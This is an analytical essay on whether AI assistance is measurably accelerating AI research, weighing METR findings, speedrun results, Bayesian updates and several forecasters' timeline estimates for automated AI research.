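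Companies can spend less by testing ideas on small models first, as long as the results carry over to larger ones. METR also expects some research on leading models to be cheap to check, such as improvements to later training stages or the code that runs finished models. A speedup in checkable problems is therefore good evidence about those parts of the work, but weaker evidence about choosing which large experiments to run.

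Even when AI greatly improves one part of a project, the effect on the whole can be small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made one important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The size of a speedup also depends on how well optimized the code already was. Claude's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's internal training-code test came on code with plenty of room for improvement, whereas contestants had tuned the speedrun code for almost two years before METR's agents gained 1% or 1.5%.

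Results in the speedrun were cheap to check, but that alone didn't make agents productive. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and the two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. Experiments cost far more inside an AI company, so a shortage of either good ideas or computing power could limit how much agents contribute there.

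Public records may also leave out the AI research that matters most. A company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, whereas people who find security flaws usually report them so that someone can fix them. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading AI models, including building pretraining systems, so outside contestants may get less help from Claude than Anthropic's own researchers do.

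## Does a missing speedup count against automated AI research arriving soon?

In 2025 and early 2026, public data showed no clear sign that AI help was speeding up AI progress. Some people took this as evidence that full automation of AI research was still years away. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. If AI were helping researchers a lot, AI would already be improving noticeably faster.
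2. AI isn't improving noticeably faster.
3. So AI isn't helping researchers much.
4. AI would have to help a lot before it could do all of the research, so full automation isn't close.

Few people wrote down every step of the argument, but several relied on part of it. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025), Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, mainly because METR's trend pointed to time horizons of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. AI assistance could push progress above the trend, but Greenblatt wrote that for the forecast to come true that way, "you really need a pretty massive speedup relatively soon".

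Others have used the pace of progress to estimate when AI will automate research. The AI Futures Project had published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the spring, Todd wrote that an upward curve in benchmark results would be "the clearest signal of an acceleration", but that it was too early to tell whether there was one. Todd expected something like human-level AI in three to four years if the trends continued, and in one to two years if they sped up.

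Popst, commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, was more doubtful. The Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers, and Popst suggested that this speedup was a temporary effect of methods that companies had only just begun to scale up.

### Would a large gain already show?

The public data did look straight after a bend in 2024. Epoch AI's index then rose by a steady 14 points a year, with no clear second bend.

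But a straight line is weak evidence that AI wasn't helping much. If AI had made researchers at every leading company twice as fast at the end of 2025, overall progress would be 1.31 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. With a four-month delay, the first affected models would come out at the end of April 2026. If time horizons had been doubling every 4.3 months, they would be only about 10% longer by the end of June than on the old trend, while METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two. Companies may also be using better models than the ones on the public chart.

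A single chart can also miss progress on kinds of task it doesn't measure. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times as long, and raised the forecast for that year's progress partly because of this mistake. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's.

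### Could a straight line already include AI help?

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, objects to forecasts that add a speedup from AI help to METR's trend. It asks, "Doesn't the current plot already factor in AI coding assistance?" If it does, extending the trend already counts some future help, and adding a speedup counts that help twice.

How much this matters depends on how much AI was helping. Anthropic's staff recalled a productivity gain of about 20% in August 2024. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes overall progress about 7% faster, so the trend up to then included little AI help that could be counted twice. A straight line also accounts for future help only if that help keeps growing at its old rate. If it grows faster, progress should still rise above the line.

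Growing help from AI can also leave the trend line straight by offsetting an obstacle that would have slowed progress. Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* discusses one such obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish a task before it gets a grade, so longer tasks take more compute per grade. On METR's November trend, time horizons grow tenfold a year, while training compute has been growing four- to fivefold. If the compute for each attempt grew in proportion to task length, companies could run only about half as many attempts each year as the year before.

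Goedecke suggests that companies may have avoided a slowdown by using their chips far more efficiently, mostly by fixing careless mistakes. In one story about GPT-4, the training code added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Agents are good at finding faults like this, as they have shown at Anthropic and in the NanoGPT speedrun. If agents now do much of this work, AI could be helping a lot even though the trend stays straight. Nobody has measured how often agents fix such mistakes, and Goedecke doubts that anyone knows whether progress would otherwise be slowing.

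The argument's opening claim therefore holds only if nothing else was slowing progress down.

### How late could the speedup come?

Even if AI help really was small, full automation might still be fairly close, because most of the speedup could come as the last parts of the work are automated. Suppose AI does a share f of researchers' work without taking any of their time, and doesn't speed up the rest. Researcher uplift is then 1/(1 − f). The table converts this uplift to overall progress with Greenblatt's formula, ignoring diminishing returns.

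| Share of the work AI does | Researcher uplift | Overall progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.3x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.8x |
| 90% | 10x | 2.7x |
| 99% | 100x | 8.7x |

If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work every six months, the overall pace would rise from 1x to 1.3x in two and a half years, then to 2.7x in only two more. In 2025, Greenblatt similarly expected a large speedup only from much more capable AI. On this view, the absence of a speedup shows that full automation isn't a few months away, but we can't tell from it whether full automation is two years away or ten.

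AI can also help a lot without being close to working alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that tests of how well AI does research by itself are a poor guide to how much a company is speeding up. Events in 2026 support this. Greenblatt sketched a timeline to show what Anthropic's forecast would require. In it, AI makes research engineers five times as fast by September 2026 and usually completes engineering tasks that take people many months. In October, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12x, which was ahead of the timeline, though only in informal polls. But the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks, which seems far behind it.

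### How much should a missing bend change your mind?

Imagine a reader in spring 2026 who gives full automation by the end of 2028 a 30% chance. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move that estimate:

new odds = old odds × P(no bend | soon) / P(no bend | far off)

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. If the reader expected to see no bend with 80% probability if automation was coming soon and 95% if it was far off, seeing no bend changes the odds to 2.4 to 6.65, or about 27%. The table repeats the calculation for different expectations. The probabilities are all made up.

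| What the reader believes | Chance of a bend by now if automation is soon | Chance of a bend by now if it is far off | New estimate after no bend | New estimate after a bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help is still too small or recent to show | 20% | 5% | 27% | 63% |
| Large help comes years before full automation | 70% | 5% | 12% | 86% |
| Other causes often bend the trend | 35% | 25% | 27% | 38% |

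A missing bend matters a lot only to the reader in the middle row, who was confident that one should already have appeared. That confidence is hard to justify for spring 2026, given the delays, measurement error and late rise described above. Seeing a bend would have been more informative than not seeing one, unless other causes were likely to produce it. Reinforcement learning probably produced a bend in 2024, so the bottom row is the most realistic for public data.

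A missing speedup is stronger evidence against an early date than against a later one. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 required a large speedup by mid-2026. Someone might have given that forecast a 6% chance, and put the chance of seeing no speedup in mid-2026 at 10% if the forecast was right and 90% if it was wrong. If they then saw no speedup, they should have lowered the 6% to below 1%.

Greenblatt made an update of this kind in August 2025. At the start of the year, Greenblatt thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by the summer. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but much slower than that. Greenblatt's estimate for full automation by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to about 15%, while the estimate for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. If Greenblatt was following Bayes' rule, the first drop implies that Greenblatt considered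 2025's progress about half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. For 2033, the ratio was about 0.8. The missing speedup was one expected from reinforcement learning and larger training runs, so these numbers don't show how much a missing speedup from AI assistance should lower the estimates.

People who start with different probabilities can also see the same chart and still disagree widely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works. The report also describes a scenario in which research speeds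 up enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside it.

### What does a visible speedup imply?

In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right, AI progress had noticeably sped up inside at least one company while public data still showed no noticeable speedup.

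Davidson separates two conclusions people might draw from this. The first is that full automation of AI research will arrive sooner. The second is that AI progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, which is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen through better software alone, even if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

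Davidson thinks the case for an earlier date is strong, because AI already speeds up research more than he had thought and is improving faster. The case for an explosion is more complicated because it requires a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, the extra labor increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI.

| Stage | What Davidson takes from METR's findings | How his view changed |
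|---|---|---|
| More capable AI → more research labor | Labor grew quickly while the capability index rose by about two years' worth of progress | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labor → more total research effort | Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute | Slightly stronger |
| More effort → more capable AI | Some of the speedup came from AI becoming easier to improve | A bit stronger |

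The middle stage changed least because a doubling doesn't test whether a shortage of compute would stop the speedup at several times today's pace. Davidson had ruled out strong bottleneck views in a first version of the essay six days earlier. He now says only that the doubling counts against the most extreme one, unless hiring or experiment compute had grown much faster. Tadepalli made a similar point later that month.

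The loop still seems to have been too weak to sustain itself in 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would make research 3.9 times as fast. Even if all of that gain had come within a year, while Anthropic's index rose by 29 points, research would have sped up by only about 5% per point. That is a third of what Cunningham and colleagues' model requires, though their model uses Epoch AI's index, which may have different units. The gain per point could be much larger near full automation, which is the period Davidson is asking about.

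He calls the overall evidence for accelerating progress definite but not overwhelming, and thinks it "could still go either way". In the first version, he estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop, and said society couldn't handle even that pace.

### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project drew a much stronger conclusion five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35%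 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

They estimate that AI help is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. They therefore tried several methods to get a new date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
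|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their model with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation but still give dates in 2027 or 2028. So, as Davidson's distinction suggests, a short wait doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But the methods aren't independent, since they rely heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's data about itself, including Claude's ratings of its own role.

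The February date looks the least reliable. In the median run that passed the filter, AI's research taste (its judgment about what to try) matched a typical researcher's by September 2026, although Anthropic had reported in June that research taste was still one of Claude's weaknesses. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup to have been only 1.2x in May, the dates moved later. A model that assigned the observed speedup such a low probability may also be wrong in ways that affect its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions.

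The group's forecasts had already moved later and then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave later dates, but by April Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Cotra also considers what happens if the speedup compounds. A simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives AI far beyond human ability within a year. It does not establish whether later gains will be as easy to get.

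### Reasons the acceleration might fade

Nathan Lambert's March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, predicts that AI progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because each part of the self-improvement loop loses some of the gain. Lambert still expected 2026 to bring a huge step forward, so fast progress that year doesn't contradict the essay.

One loss comes from giving agents narrow goals. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. Another loss comes from adding more agents. Directing three or four helps a researcher a lot, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. Finally, people decide who gets the chips, and Lambert doubts that companies will give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute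 to run experiments from start to finish.

The limit on adding agents might remain after full automation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarizes an argument by Phil Trammell that even millions of virtual researchers could make slow progress if nobody knows how to divide their work and combine the results. This differs from a shortage of chips, which would hold back even a perfectly organized team.

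Limited training compute could hold back automated researchers too, if some software improvements work only in larger training runs. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but thinks the evidence for it is shaky, and that automated researchers could plausibly get around the problem. It adds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software had been improving, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. The net effect is unclear.

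AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that AI will behave like earlier technologies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. A doubling at one company is too small to show that this has happened.

The forecasts should become easier to tell apart during 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate before the end of the year. If Lambert is right, staff will report ever larger gains from their agents while the pace levels off. Either result could take months to show up in public charts, so evidence over the next year will depend heavily on whether companies let outsiders see their unreleased models again.
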